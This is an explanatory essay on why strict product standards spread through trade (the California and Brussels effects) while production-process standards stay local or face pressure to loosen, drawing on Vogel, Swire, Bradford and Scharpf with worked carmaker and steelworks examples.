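# Why product standards trade up while production-process standards stay local or race down

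## Product standards, process standards and regulatory competition

A product standard regulates the properties of a good, and a process standard regulates how manufacturers make it. A limit on a car's exhaust emissions is a product standard, which an inspector can check by testing the car. A limit on the sulphur dioxide that a steelworks releases while making steel for the car is a process standard, and no test on the finished car will show whether the steelworks obeyed it. Although both rules limit air pollution and cost manufacturers money, scholars of trade have argued since the mid-1990s that open markets affect them differently. They argue that strict exhaust limits tend to spread from one country to others, while strict limits on steelworks tend to stay where a government first passed them or come under pressure to loosen.

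### Rules on goods and rules on making them

Trade lawyers discuss process standards under the heading "processes and production methods", or PPMs. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) defines these as the way producers manufacture goods and extract or harvest natural resources. The category therefore covers fishing methods, the treatment of farm animals and forest management as well as factory emissions. A process standard can require a particular technology, ban one, or set a ceiling on emissions and let the producer decide how to stay under it.

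The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2017) calls voluntary rules "standards" and mandatory ones "technical regulations". Imports that fail a technical regulation cannot be sold, so compliance is a condition of market access. The literature on trade and regulation mostly ignores this distinction and calls binding rules standards too.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used steel to explain why the two kinds of rule differ in *Negative and Positive Integration in the Political Economy of European Welfare States* (1995). He wrote that steel from a high-emission furnace is "indistinguishable" from steel made with the most expensive controls, and that a car is the same whether or not the workers who built it had paid sick leave. The rules also differ in enforcement, which the American legal scholar Peter Swire illustrated in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (1996) by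 comparing a car with a smokestack. California can enforce its exhaust limits on every carmaker because the cars come to California. To enforce a smokestack limit on a factory in Nevada, it would have to monitor pollution there, which costs more and requires Nevada's permission.

Rules for making medicines share features of both product and process standards. The way a firm makes an injectable drug determines whether the drug is pure and sterile, and testing uses up the sample, so a laboratory cannot test every vial. Regulators therefore protect patients by setting rules for the factory. Such a rule is a product-related process standard, which governs production because the production method affects the safety or quality of the finished item. Trade law groups these rules with product standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers "product characteristics or their related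 processes and production methods". The OECD reads this as including process rules only so far as they affect the product itself, which excludes a limit on a steelworks' chimney emissions.

These borderline rules are useful for finding out why product standards spread. If product standards spread because inspectors can check goods at the border, rules for drug factories should stay local. If they spread because importing countries want to protect their own buyers, drug-factory rules should spread much as exhaust limits do.

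Whether a rule is a product or process standard also depends on which company's product we consider. A rule that factory presses must have safety guards is a process standard for the carmaker that uses the press and a product standard for the company that builds it. Scharpf accepts a version of this point made by the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who observed that factory safety and environmental rules can obstruct trade in machine tools.

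### Where the harm falls

A negative externality is harm to people who neither make nor buy a product. The OECD distinguishes between harm caused by using or disposing of a product and harm caused by making it. The type of harm largely determines which government has a reason to act.

Cars give off exhaust fumes where people drive them, so a government can protect its residents by checking imported cars, wherever they were built. Smoke from the steelworks that supplied the metal settles on the people who live near the plant. People in the importing country don't breathe that smoke, so they have little selfish reason to insist on a cleaner furnace. The government that regulates the steelworks must weigh the health of people living nearby against local jobs and tax receipts.

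Pollution can also drift across a border, which makes the incentives worse. As Swire points out, a state can keep the benefits of an industry while people downwind, who have no vote there, bear part of the damage. Some production harm reaches everybody. The OECD's 1997 study gives the hypothetical example of a ban on imported computer chips whose makers clean them with CFCs, solvents that damage the ozone layer. Greenhouse gases raise the same problem on a larger scale, and the OECD's *Trade-related measures based on processes and production methods* reviews rules that governments have tied to the emissions from making and transporting particular products. In such cases the importing country has a stake in how foreigners produce, even though the imported product looks the same as any other. The car and the steelworks therefore differ both in how easy they are to check and in where the harm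 occurs. These differences usually go together, but one can exist without the other.

### Competition between governments

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules in response to each other's to keep or win trade and investment. The best-known model comes from American company law. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) recounts how a business could take its charter (the legal act that creates a corporation) from any US state and then operate in all the others. Chartering brought in revenue, so states relaxed their requirements to attract it, and Delaware won the competition. Swire quotes a 1904 denunciation of this competition and Justice Louis Brandeis of the Supreme Court, who wrote in 1933 that the race "was one not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary condemned a "race for the bottom" in which states favoured managers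 over shareholders, and he called for a federal minimum.

Writers later applied the name "Delaware effect" to factories moving to places with lax pollution rules, known as pollution havens, and then to competition among countries. The comparison is loose because moving a steelworks costs far more than the paperwork needed to move a corporate charter. A firm has reason to relocate a plant only if it saves more on compliance than it spends on moving, so Delaware's experience is weak evidence about heavy industry.

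Swire takes the standard account of such a race from the legal scholar Richard Revesz. Two identical states each set their environmental standards at seven on a ten-point scale, the level that best balances clean air against its cost. One state lowers its standards to attract factories from the other, which then lowers its own to get them back. Both finish at four, with the same number of factories, the same wages and the same tax receipts as before, but dirtier air. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A federal minimum of seven would prevent this outcome.

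Revesz presented this account in order to reject it. He relied on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which a state relaxes its rules only when residents gain more from higher wages than they lose from dirtier air. On that view, competition does produce laxer rules, and the result is efficient. Swire replied that the model leaves out most of what makes environmental policy difficult, because it assumes that no pollution leaves the state, that officials can measure every cost and benefit, and that they do what residents want. Engel, another legal scholar, objected that the efficiency arguments had little empirical basis. Scholars of company law have had much the same dispute. Ralph Winter, later a judge, agreed with Cary that states had loosened their rules but thought shareholders were better off, because companies governed by bad rules would have trouble raising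 capital.

Swire therefore separates two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" conflates: whether rules get laxer, and whether people are worse off as a result. A full race to the bottom requires both. Governments loosen their rules in turn, and all end up with less protection than each would have preferred.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Public debate usually focuses on whether globalisation strengthens or weakens protective rules. Vogel and Kagan add the possibility that it makes little or no difference. They also discuss a "political drag effect", more often called regulatory chill, in which governments keep existing rules but hold back from tightening them. Each of these four outcomes requires different evidence.

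| Outcome | What governments do | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Trading up (the California effect) | Trading partners of a large, strict market adopt its rule or something close to it | Adoptions that follow the strict market's rule, above all in countries that sell a lot there, with exporters in favour |
| Rules stay local | Strict governments keep their rules and lax ones keep theirs | A lasting gap, while strict governments go on tightening when their own voters want it |
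| Regulatory chill | Governments do not pass rules they would otherwise pass | A shortfall against what the same government would have done without foreign competition |
| Race to the bottom (the Delaware effect) | Governments loosen in turn | Cuts in rules or enforcement, each in response to a rival's cut, down to a level that none of them prefers |

Similar laws in two countries do not prove that trade spread a rule from one to the other. Vogel and Kagan cite the political scientist Colin Bennett, who listed other routes: officials copy what they admire abroad, experts in different countries confer, governments sign agreements, and outside interests apply pressure. Legal spread, in which a second government enacts the rule, is also distinct from voluntary spread, in which firms follow a foreign rule that no law at home requires. For example, a carmaker that builds all its cars to Californian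 limits changes the cars on the road in other places, even if the law there stays the same.

Some scholars look for evidence of a race in convergence, the tendency of national rules to grow more alike. The political scientist Miles Kahler reasoned that a completed race to the bottom would have left no tax havens, since everyone would already be at the bottom. But Vogel and Kagan note that a race in either direction can leave rules closer together or further apart, because some governments may change their rules a lot and others hardly at all. The order and direction of the changes are better evidence of a race than the size of the gap between national rules.

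Chill is the hardest of the four to detect because the law stays the same, as it does when a rule stays local. The difference is in what the government would have done otherwise, and there is no repeal and often not even a bill to show that. Pollution figures don't reveal it either. David Wheeler of the World Bank found that air quality had improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of economic opening. This is evidence against a general race to the bottom, but as Vogel and Kagan say of such studies, governments may still have stopped short of the protection their citizens wanted because they feared losing business. That fear can hold a government back even if it is mistaken.

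American child labour law illustrates the problem. Early in the twentieth century, states could not keep out goods that children had made in neighbouring states. According to Swire, the industrial North worried that factories would leave for the South, where child labour was still legal, and this slowed reform until the Supreme Court upheld federal minimum standards in 1941. Scharpf treats the episode as the model case of regulatory competition. Both mainly describe chill, in which states fail to pass new laws, rather than the repeal of existing ones. The case also suggests that one could test for the effects of competition by removing it and seeing whether stricter rules follow. The test is imperfect because a national legislature may want different rules than the states did.

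Researchers can also look for indirect signs, such as bills that sponsors withdrew after warnings about competitors, or governments that tighten rules on sheltered industries but not on exporters. Enforcement matters too, because a government can stop sending inspectors without changing the law. Vogel and Kagan report Gareth Porter's suggestion that rapidly industrialising countries are "stuck at the bottom" in this way, but add that he offered no systematic evidence.

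Politicians' statements are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The American Prospect's *Can European Social Market Survive 1992* (1991) described competition between regional governments as causing "a decided inhibition on regulation", if not quite a race to the bottom. Scharpf's *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration* (1997) went further and called lost competitiveness a "practically unbeatable 'killer argument'" against stricter environmental process rules proposed by one country alone. He was writing about countries with similar productivity, and he said the argument worked even where no race to the bottom followed. But two years earlier he had observed that some governments welcome foreign competition because it helps them push through deregulation they wanted anyway, so a minister who blames competitors may be giving an excuse.

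### The claim under test

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that under certain conditions open trade spreads the strict product standards of large, rich markets to the countries that sell there. Scharpf (1995 to 1997), Swire (1996) and Jonathan Golub (2000) limited the argument to products. They argued that trade does not spread strict process standards in this way, and that these standards stay local or come under pressure to loosen.

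Vogel acknowledged, according to Vogel and Kagan, that the effect might be largely confined to product rules, so the disagreement is smaller than it may appear. His mechanism depends on exporters, who come to favour a strict rule at home once they already meet it abroad. Scharpf argues that cost divides richer and poorer governments when they negotiate over process rules.

The three critics reach somewhat different conclusions about process standards. Swire expects competition to weaken most environmental rules, and he says Vogel's argument does not cover factory pollution, water quality, forests or wetlands. Scharpf's remark about the killer argument describes regulatory chill. Golub, whose findings Vogel and Kagan summarise, found that the European Union's common process standards often wrote down what most member states already did, so standards rose slightly or not at all, but did not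 race to the bottom. His examples do not all fit the distinction between process and product standards, because they include detergents and the content of fuel oil, which look like properties of products.

One weakness of race-to-the-bottom theory, according to Holzinger and Knill (2004), is that it fails to separate product standards from process standards. They consider races to the top more likely for products. By 2001, Scharpf himself had become more cautious, writing in *What Have We Learned* that two-way distinctions like this could be only one part of a fuller explanation of why governments succeed in regulating some things and not others.

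## How strict product standards spread through trade

Vogel's explanation of trading up starts with the interests of exporters. When the government of a large, rich market sets a strict product standard, foreign manufacturers redesign the product to keep selling it there. Many of them then find it cheaper to sell the new design everywhere than to make two versions. At home, however, they compete with local firms that still sell a cheaper, non-compliant version. This gives them a reason to ask their own government for the strict rule, so companies that would normally oppose a costly regulation end up supporting it.

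Vogel named this the California effect because the federal government and other states followed California's limits on car exhaust. Vogel and Kagan describe it as the opposite of the Delaware effect. A carmaker must meet California's exhaust limits to sell cars there, even if it moves its factory elsewhere.

### One design or two

Whether a manufacturer sells its redesigned product everywhere depends on costs. Suppose a carmaker sells in its home country, where exhaust limits are lax, and exports to a country where they are strict. Meeting the strict limit adds $300 to the cost of each car. The company could keep building a cheaper version for buyers at home, but the separate engineering, testing, parts and production runs would cost $150 million a year.

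The exported cars cost $300 more whatever the company does at home, so they don't affect its choice, which depends on how many cars it sells in the lax market.

| Cars sold in the lax market each year | Extra cost of using one design | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | $120 million | $150 million | One design, by $30 million |
| 500,000 | $150 million | $150 million | No difference |
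| 600,000 | $180 million | $150 million | Two versions, by $30 million |

The company saves money by using one design for both markets when *c* × *q* < *F*, where *c* is the extra cost per car, *q* is the number of cars it sells in the lax market each year, and *F* is the yearly cost of a second version. With *c* at $300 and *F* at $150 million, the break-even point is 500,000 cars a year.

Whether a company makes one version or two therefore depends on how much it sells in the strict market. A carmaker that sells a million cars a year will make one version if 600,000 of them go to the strict country, but will keep two if only 400,000 do. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, likewise expect exporters to have more reason to sell a similar product at home when strict markets take a larger share of their sales. They add that several smaller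 countries with similar rules may together act as one large market. A larger market also gives a company more reason to redesign its product in the first place, because it brings in more revenue to cover the cost.

Both cost figures vary between products. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that offering two versions is expensive when developers must change a fundamental feature early on and then maintain two lines of development in parallel. A carmaker can vary a warning label for almost nothing, but a different engine is expensive. They also note that customers elsewhere may take compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy. If buyers in the lax country would pay $100 more for the cleaner car, the net cost of the single design would fall to $200 a car, and a company selling 600,000 cars there would now choose the single design.

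### Why exporters ask for the same law at home

The carmaker that sells 400,000 cars at home has saved $30 million by dropping its second version, but each car still costs $300 more to build than a similar car from a local rival. It must either raise its price by $300 and lose customers or hold its price and give up $120 million a year.

A law that applied the strict limit to every car sold at home would close this gap. The exporter's costs would stay the same because its cars already comply, while its rivals' costs would rise by $300 a car. If prices rose by the same amount, the exporter would recover its $120 million, minus its losses from lower sales. It might even gain an advantage of $100 a car if rivals with no experience of the technology had to spend $400 a car to comply.

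A company that still makes two versions may also want the law. For the carmaker selling 600,000 cars at home, the law would add $180 million in compliance costs but save the $150 million cost of the second version. Raising the price by $50 a car would cover the remaining $30 million. A local firm that does not export has no second version to drop, so it would have to raise its price by the full $300 a car. Exporters therefore have less reason than local firms to oppose the law, even if they still make two versions.

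Foreign investment can create similar pressure. Perkins and Neumayer use the term "investing-up" for when multinational companies bring cleaner technology to their subsidiaries in countries with lax rules and then press for stricter rules there. Much like exporters, these companies want stricter rules because local competitors that only meet the existing rule can undercut them and would find a stricter one harder to meet.

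Companies seldom campaign for such laws alone. Vogel and Kagan expect them to act alongside environmental or consumer groups, which political economists call a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. Yandle added that regulators are content too, since a blanket closing law is easy to administer.

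He arrived at the idea after joining the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He also found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition, and that they get it most easily from rules that also address a real public concern.

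In the carmaker example, environmental groups are the Baptists and the exporter is the bootlegger. The environmental groups give a public reason for the law, and the exporter's support makes it harder for the rest of the industry to call the law unworkable. Trade makes the alliance more likely because a carmaker that sold only at home would not already have a compliant design to protect.

Producers inside the strict market can have a similar motive. Vogel, quoted by Swire, argued that domestic firms often find their country's strict rules easier to meet than foreign competitors do, and so compete "by raising rather than lowering their standards". This helps explain why a rich country's industry may accept or even request a strict rule. It also means a rule may be stricter than its environmental benefit justifies, and consumers pay higher prices under such a rule. Swire notes that Vogel took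 no general position on whether the stricter standards were desirable.

The coalition can also extend to process standards. According to Vogel and Kagan, a multinational that has learned to run clean factories in strict countries may join environmentalists in seeking tougher factory rules elsewhere, because less experienced competitors would struggle to meet them. They left open how far this offsets the ordinary business interest in weak process standards. An exporter must meet a strict country's product standards to sell there, but a multinational can usually choose how cleanly to run a factory in a lax country.

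Swire also describes a demonstration effect, which Vogel emphasised less. Before a government introduces a demanding standard, manufacturers can argue that no one knows how to meet it or what it will cost. Once they sell compliant products in one jurisdiction, regulators elsewhere can see that the standard is feasible at a reasonable price. A government can learn from California's experience even if its own industry sells nothing there, so the effect does not depend on exporters coming to support the stricter standard.

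### Conditions for trading up

Vogel and Kagan drew on the research that followed *Trading Up* to identify four conditions that make the California effect more likely: the rule is a product standard; the strict country's market is large relative to that of the country expected to follow it; the cost of changing the rule is low compared with the value of market access; and the follower's main export market has considerably stricter standards than the follower.

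Trade spreads the main customer's standards, whether strict or lax, so more trade does not always lead to stricter standards. Canada illustrates this. In 1997, the political scientist George Hoberg and his colleagues considered the country fortunate that its largest trading partner, the United States, tended to have fairly strict standards. Only 3 per cent of Canadian exports went to Mexico at the time. Had the figure been 80 per cent, they argued, the pressures on Canadian regulation would have been quite different.

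Which market is strictest can also change. Vogel writes in *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard* that American health, safety and environmental rules were typically the strictest in the world from 1960 to 1990. Since then, many important European Union standards have been stricter than the federal American ones.

The cost of compliance can keep a strict standard from spreading. Vogel and Kagan cite Sebastiaan Princen's work on the European ban on hormone-treated beef, which closed an important export market to the United States. The American government still did not adopt the European rule, which would have been expensive to meet. Princen also stressed that the strict country must have a legal right to keep non-compliant goods out. If a trade agreement forbids this, foreign producers don't need to redesign their products. Perkins and Neumayer note that World Trade Organization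 rules allow governments to ban imports that fail environmental product standards, so foreign producers must meet those standards to sell in countries that enforce them this way.

Kahler questioned how far the argument extends beyond environmental and consumer rules. The argument assumes that countries with large markets want strict regulation. Rich countries usually want clean air and safe food, but in finance or telecommunications they may prefer looser rules, partly because their own firms lobby for them. They may then spread looser rules instead of strict ones.

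Kahler's other objection is that an exporter will support the strict rule at home only if the rule adds less to its production costs than the company gains from working to similar standards everywhere and from making competitors meet them too. In the carmaker example, if compliance added $3,000 to each car instead of $300, one design would be cheaper only for a company selling fewer than 50,000 cars at home. Kahler thought that environmental regulation in rich countries might meet this condition and that taxation probably would not, because a company gains little efficiency from paying the same tax rate in two countries and so has little to offset a higher bill. The objection narrows Vogel's argument without contradicting it, since with exhaust limits the savings of scale are large and the cost per unit is a small part of the price.

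Even a product standard can fail to spread if buyers can get round it. Swire observes that people near a state border can shop on the other side, which weakens the rule and gives shops inside the state a reason to lobby against it. Small states such as Delaware are therefore poorly placed to start a California effect, as are states like New York where many people live close to a border. Goods that companies use in production can be even harder to regulate. If California alone had required oil tankers to have double hulls, shippers could have delivered through other states' ports. Swire concludes that the effect works best for consumer goods in large jurisdictions, where buying or using the product elsewhere is inconvenient.

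### Bradford's Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, applied Vogel's argument to the European Union and called the result the Brussels effect. She argues that a large market is necessary but not sufficient. A jurisdiction must also be able to enforce its rules, have a political preference for strict ones, and regulate targets that cannot easily move elsewhere. Companies must also be unable or unwilling to vary their products or conduct by market, a condition she calls non-divisibility.

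Market size still limits how far a strict standard spreads. Bradford reports that a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little influence on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but did influence Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many there. Enforcement capacity matters because foreign companies have little reason to obey a government that cannot detect and exclude non-compliant goods. A preference for strict rules matters because a company that wants a single design will choose one that satisfies its most demanding market, and that design will usually satisfy laxer markets too.

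Bradford expects rules on consumer goods to spread further than rules on capital because a rule spreads only if its targets stay in the jurisdiction. European consumers remain in Europe when the EU tightens food safety law, so a company must comply or lose them. If the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could move their business to another financial centre, and the tax would drive away the activity it was meant to regulate. Shipowners can likewise escape strict rules by registering a vessel under another country's flag.

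Non-divisibility is a broader version of the carmaker's choice between one design and two. The carmaker makes one design because a second would cost too much, and Dow Chemical announced for the same reason that all its production would comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. Bradford adds cases in which it is legally or technically impractical for a company to separate its business by market. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger failed everywhere, because two firms cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. Both companies were American, and American authorities had cleared the deal. Her technical example is Google's handling of personal data. The company had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe, but she expected that new technology might remove such obstacles.

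Growing different genetically modified crops for different markets is difficult for both technical and economic reasons. American farmers could in principle grow one variety for Europe and another for home buyers, but to keep them apart they would have to stop pollen drifting between fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers have therefore grown only varieties that the EU has approved.

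Bradford cites cars as a product that companies can vary by market, because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different regional emission limits. This seems to conflict with Vogel's use of car exhaust as his leading case. The two accounts are compatible if exporters support strict laws at home even while making two versions, as the carmaker selling 600,000 cars might. Laws can then spread through trade even though designs do not. Perkins and Neumayer's statistical study examines this spread of laws, linking developing countries' exhaust limits to those of the countries that buy their cars.

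Bradford also rejects the view that the effect is largely confined to product standards, citing competition and privacy law. But she accepts that wages, working hours and holidays are divisible, meaning that a company can follow European labour law in its European offices and a laxer law elsewhere. It saves little by applying one minimum wage everywhere. This is a reason for labour standards to stay local whether or not an inspector can see them in the finished product.

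Critics have asked whether these conditions will last. In *Taking Empires Seriously*, a review of Bradford's later book on digital regulation, Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) argue that she pays too little attention to the cost of complying with EU rules and to uncertainty about that cost. They also suggest that markets in the Asia-Pacific region or South America might one day have comparable purchasing power and laxer data rules. Companies would then have less to lose by leaving Europe, and the EU might feel pressure to relax its own law. In the carmaker example, growth in the lax market raises *q*, and once *q* passes the break-even point, the company goes back to making two versions.

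### Spread through companies and spread through law

Bradford calls voluntary spread the "de facto" Brussels effect and legal spread the "de jure" one. She stresses that even voluntary compliance is often reluctant. Many foreign companies would prefer a different rule and comply only because losing the European market would cost them more.

She maintains that companies often adopt a foreign standard voluntarily even when their own governments don't make it law. American privacy, competition and food safety laws, for example, still differ from Europe's, though much global business follows the European rules. When a government does pass a similar law, it usually does so after companies have adjusted, so in her view the problem of implementing it has already been solved. That is true of exporters but much less so of their local competitors, who may be meeting the standard for the first time.

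A stricter standard improves air quality more when it becomes law than when only the exporter adopts it. Suppose buyers in the carmaker's home country purchase a million cars a year, 400,000 of them from the exporter and the rest from local firms. If the exporter builds all its cars to the stricter standard, 40 per cent of new cars become cleaner, whereas a law would cover all of them. The exporter can also reverse its decision without asking anyone, and would have reason to if its home sales grew to 600,000. Repealing a law is harder, and Yandle's account suggests that this is because the companies and campaigners who won it both have reasons to defend it.

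Laws can also spread by routes that have little to do with exporters. Siegmann and Anderljung add one to Bennett's list: a government may accept a foreign rule as a condition of a trade agreement. Within the EU, according to Golub, strict German, Dutch and Danish product standards kept out goods from other member states, and the EU often responded by setting common standards close to the strict level. Market access created the pressure for these standards, but they became law across the EU because it could legislate for every member state. Vogel and Kagan therefore use the term "California effect" only when market forces spread strict standards, and treat common legislation like the EU's as a separate route.

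## Scharpf's argument that costly process standards are pushed down

A carmaker that meets a strict foreign exhaust limit has a reason to want the same law at home. A strict limit on steelworks gives foreign mills no such reason, because they can sell in the strict country without meeting it. *Community and Autonomy* (Scharpf, 2010) reprints two essays, from 1996 and 1997, in which he worked out what this means for rules on production. He was writing about the European Union, whose members had opened their markets to one another and could also pass common laws.

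In the decades after the Second World War, governments controlled imports and the movement of capital. Competing firms mostly faced the same national rules, so they could all pass the cost of a new rule on to their customers without losing profits. Scharpf thought this was why capitalism did as well in Sweden, with its powerful unions, as in the United States. Once markets opened, a firm that raised its prices to pay for a new domestic rule lost sales to imports. He expected profits and investment to fall, and some firms to close or move abroad.

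### What a strict state could keep out

The treaty in force when Scharpf wrote banned import quotas and any national measure with the same effect. Article 36 exempted restrictions that protect public morality, public security or the health and life of humans, animals and plants. Article 36 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* keeps this exemption and bars governments from using it for "a disguised restriction on trade".

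The European Court of Justice tested a national rule against this exception in its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment. Germany had barred a French liqueur because it contained less alcohol than German law required, and defended the requirement as a health measure. The Court rejected that defence and ordered Germany to admit the liqueur. After the judgment, a member state had to accept goods legally sold in another unless its own rule served a valid purpose such as health or safety.

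A state could therefore exclude a car with unsafe brakes, but not a safe car from a factory without paid sick leave. In *A New Social Contract?*, Scharpf (1996) found no clause that would let a state exclude or tax goods because of how a foreign firm had made them. World trade law left governments slightly more room. EU law has since become less rigid than he described. The Court has accepted, on environmental grounds, several national renewable-energy schemes that restrict trade, although electricity from a wind farm is the same as electricity from a coal plant.

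### What the rule costs a steelworks

Suppose a government requires steelworks to clean their emissions, which costs $20 per tonne of steel. A steelworks that makes 2 million tonnes a year pays $40 million, while a foreign competitor selling to the same customers pays nothing.

If steel sells for $600 a tonne, the rule costs about 3 per cent of the price. A steelworks that earned $60 a tonne before the rule still earns $40 a tonne, or $80 million a year. One that earned $15 a tonne now loses $5 a tonne, or $10 million a year, and will probably close if it can't cut other costs.

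Moving abroad would save the firm the $40 million a year, but if a new plant costs $2 billion, and financing and depreciation come to 8 per cent a year, the firm would spend $160 million a year on the plant. When the old plant wears out, however, the firm must pay for a new one wherever it builds. Building abroad would then save $16 million a year if shipping steel back to its customers costs $12 a tonne, but lose $10 million a year if shipping costs $25 a tonne.

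Scharpf's argument also holds if factories stay where they are, as long as goods can cross the border freely. If foreign mills have spare capacity and can deliver steel more cheaply, customers will buy from them and the domestic mill will shrink.

In theory, a fall in the strict country's currency could offset the extra cost by making its exports cheaper. Scharpf doubted this would help much, because regulation usually burdens particular industries, while the exchange rate affects the whole economy and also responds to speculation and central bank policy.

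### Why governments can agree on products but not on production

EU governments could remove the disadvantage by adopting a common standard, but all or most of them had to agree to it in the Council of Ministers, where national ministers vote on EU laws. Scharpf simplified the negotiation to two groups, rich and poor states, which each ask for a high or a low standard. They adopt a common standard only if both groups ask for the same one. The tables below rank each group's outcomes from 3 (best) to 1 (worst), without measuring how much better one is than another.

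For product standards, the rankings are:

| | Rich states ask for high | Rich states ask for low |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor states ask for high** | Common high standard: rich 3, poor 2 | No agreement: rich 1, poor 1 |
| **Poor states ask for low** | No agreement: rich 1, poor 1 | Common low standard: rich 2, poor 3 |

Rich and poor states would each rather accept the other's standard than have no agreement. Without a common standard, each state can go on excluding goods that fail its own safety or environmental rules, and exporters lose the benefits of a large market. Bargaining may still be slow, because the two groups disagree about which standard to adopt. Rich states prefer the high standard because their consumers can afford more protection, and poor states prefer the low one because it keeps goods cheaper. Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend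 the evening together but disagree about where to go.

Strict states were also in a stronger bargaining position. The treaty allowed them to apply stricter national product rules even after the EU had adopted a common standard, so they had less to fear from a failed negotiation. Scharpf used this to explain researchers' finding that many common product standards were high.

For process standards, the rankings change:

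| | Rich states ask for high | Rich states ask for low |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor states ask for high** | Common high standard: rich 3, poor 1 | No agreement: rich 2, poor 3 |
| **Poor states ask for low** | No agreement: rich 2, poor 3 | Common low standard: rich 1, poor 2 |

The steel example shows where these rankings come from. Suppose labour costs $60 a tonne in a rich state's mill, which employs a few well-paid workers, and $70 a tonne in a poor state's mill, which employs many badly paid ones. Cleaning up emissions adds $20 a tonne in either state, and all other costs are equal.

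| Outcome | Rich state's mill | Poor state's mill | Cheaper mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement: only the rich state requires cleaning | $80 | $70 | Poor state's, by $10 |
| Common high standard: both mills clean | $80 | $90 | Rich state's, by $10 |
| Common low standard: neither mill cleans | $60 | $70 | Rich state's, by $10 |

The poor state's mill is cheaper than the rich state's only if there is no agreement, so the poor state's government ranks that outcome first. Either common standard would give the rich state's mill the advantage. The government ranks the high standard last because it would also add $20 to the poor state's costs.

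The rich state prefers the high standard because it gets clean air and a cheaper mill. Its second choice is no agreement, which lets it keep its clean air. It ranks the low standard last because Scharpf treats that standard as binding, so the rich state would have to give up its own stricter rule. Rich states therefore do best to ask for the high standard whatever the poor states do, and poor states do best to refuse it. Scharpf expected each country to keep the rules it already had.

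Wages and productivity differed widely at the time. Scharpf cites a survey by Swedish employers in which an hour of industrial labour in 1993 cost 204 Swedish kronor in Germany, 56 in Greece and 33 in Portugal. He argued that less productive economies needed low wages and low environmental costs to compete at all. As a warning, he pointed to East Germany, where industry collapsed after reunification brought in West German regulations and currency. Because both arrived together, we cannot tell from the collapse how much damage the regulations would have done alone.

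Poor states could also block a common standard, even where the treaty allowed a qualified majority to pass environmental laws. Any five of the six countries with the lowest labour costs (Portugal, Greece, Spain, Ireland, Britain and Italy) had enough votes to do so. Richer members could sometimes buy agreement with EU regional funds if the affected industry was small, but Scharpf did not think they would compensate poor states for losing much of their industry.

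### What states do without an agreement

If negotiations fail, each government sets its own rules. Two rich states with identical mills then face the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Each can win customers from the other by dropping its $20 cleaning rule, but if both drop it, neither gains an advantage and both have dirtier air.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both states would prefer a binding agreement to keep their rules, but in the bargaining game over a common process standard, the poor states prefer no agreement. Scharpf pointed out that common process standards should have been easy to adopt if all EU members had been in the position of the two rich states.

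Scharpf argued that competition is fiercest between countries that make similar goods with similar productivity, so rich countries mainly compete with one another, as do poor ones. Poor states can undercut each other, but they still rank no agreement first because they would lose more by accepting Germany's standards than they might lose in competition with their neighbours.

Social policy seemed to offer examples of governments loosening rules in turn. In 1997, Scharpf noted that after Britain had deregulated its labour market, the Netherlands extended the limits on temporary employment and Germany ended job protection in firms with ten or fewer employees. France cut employers' social insurance contributions, and Germany and Sweden cut sick pay. He thought that governments were responding to each other's moves. The sequence alone is weak evidence for this, because high unemployment gave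 each government its own reasons to cut labour costs.

### Two standards instead of one

Scharpf proposed that the EU adopt two process standards, a high one for rich members and a lower one for poor members. Each standard would stop countries in its group from undercutting one another. As the poorer members' economies grew, they could raise their standard until it matched the high one.

Adding this option gives four outcomes to rank, with 4 now the best:

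| Outcome | Rich states | Poor states |
|---|---|---|
| Common high standard | 4 | 1 |
| Two standards | 3 | 4 |
| No agreement | 2 | 3 |
| Common low standard | 1 | 2 |

Both groups prefer two standards to no agreement, so a deal becomes possible. In the steel example, the lower standard might require the poor state's mill to spend $5 a tonne on cleaning. Its costs would rise to $75, still less than the rich state's $80.

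That remaining gap is a problem for the proposal. Scharpf argued that competition from poorer countries should not deter rich ones from strict rules, because higher productivity offsets their higher costs. This may hold for specialised machinery, but steel of a given grade is much the same from any mill. If the poor state's steel is $5 cheaper, the rich state's mill will still lose orders, and its owners will still ask for a weaker rule.

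Scharpf also argued for two standards because countries that could not afford a uniform rule tried to block it or enforced it loosely. The EU found loose enforcement hard to control, and Scharpf feared that it would make other countries less willing to obey the rule. With two openly different standards, poor countries would at least have a rule they could meet. Countries in the middle, such as Britain and Italy, would face the hardest choice because they would have to decide which group to join.

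Another way to require less of poor countries was to limit pollution in the surrounding air instead of emissions from each chimney. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had moved from the emission limits Germany preferred towards the air-quality limits Britain favoured. Rich industrial regions generally had dirtier air, so they had to do more to meet the same limit. Scharpf called this a lucky accident that would not have helped with child labour. Limits on local air quality also don't control pollution that travels a long way.

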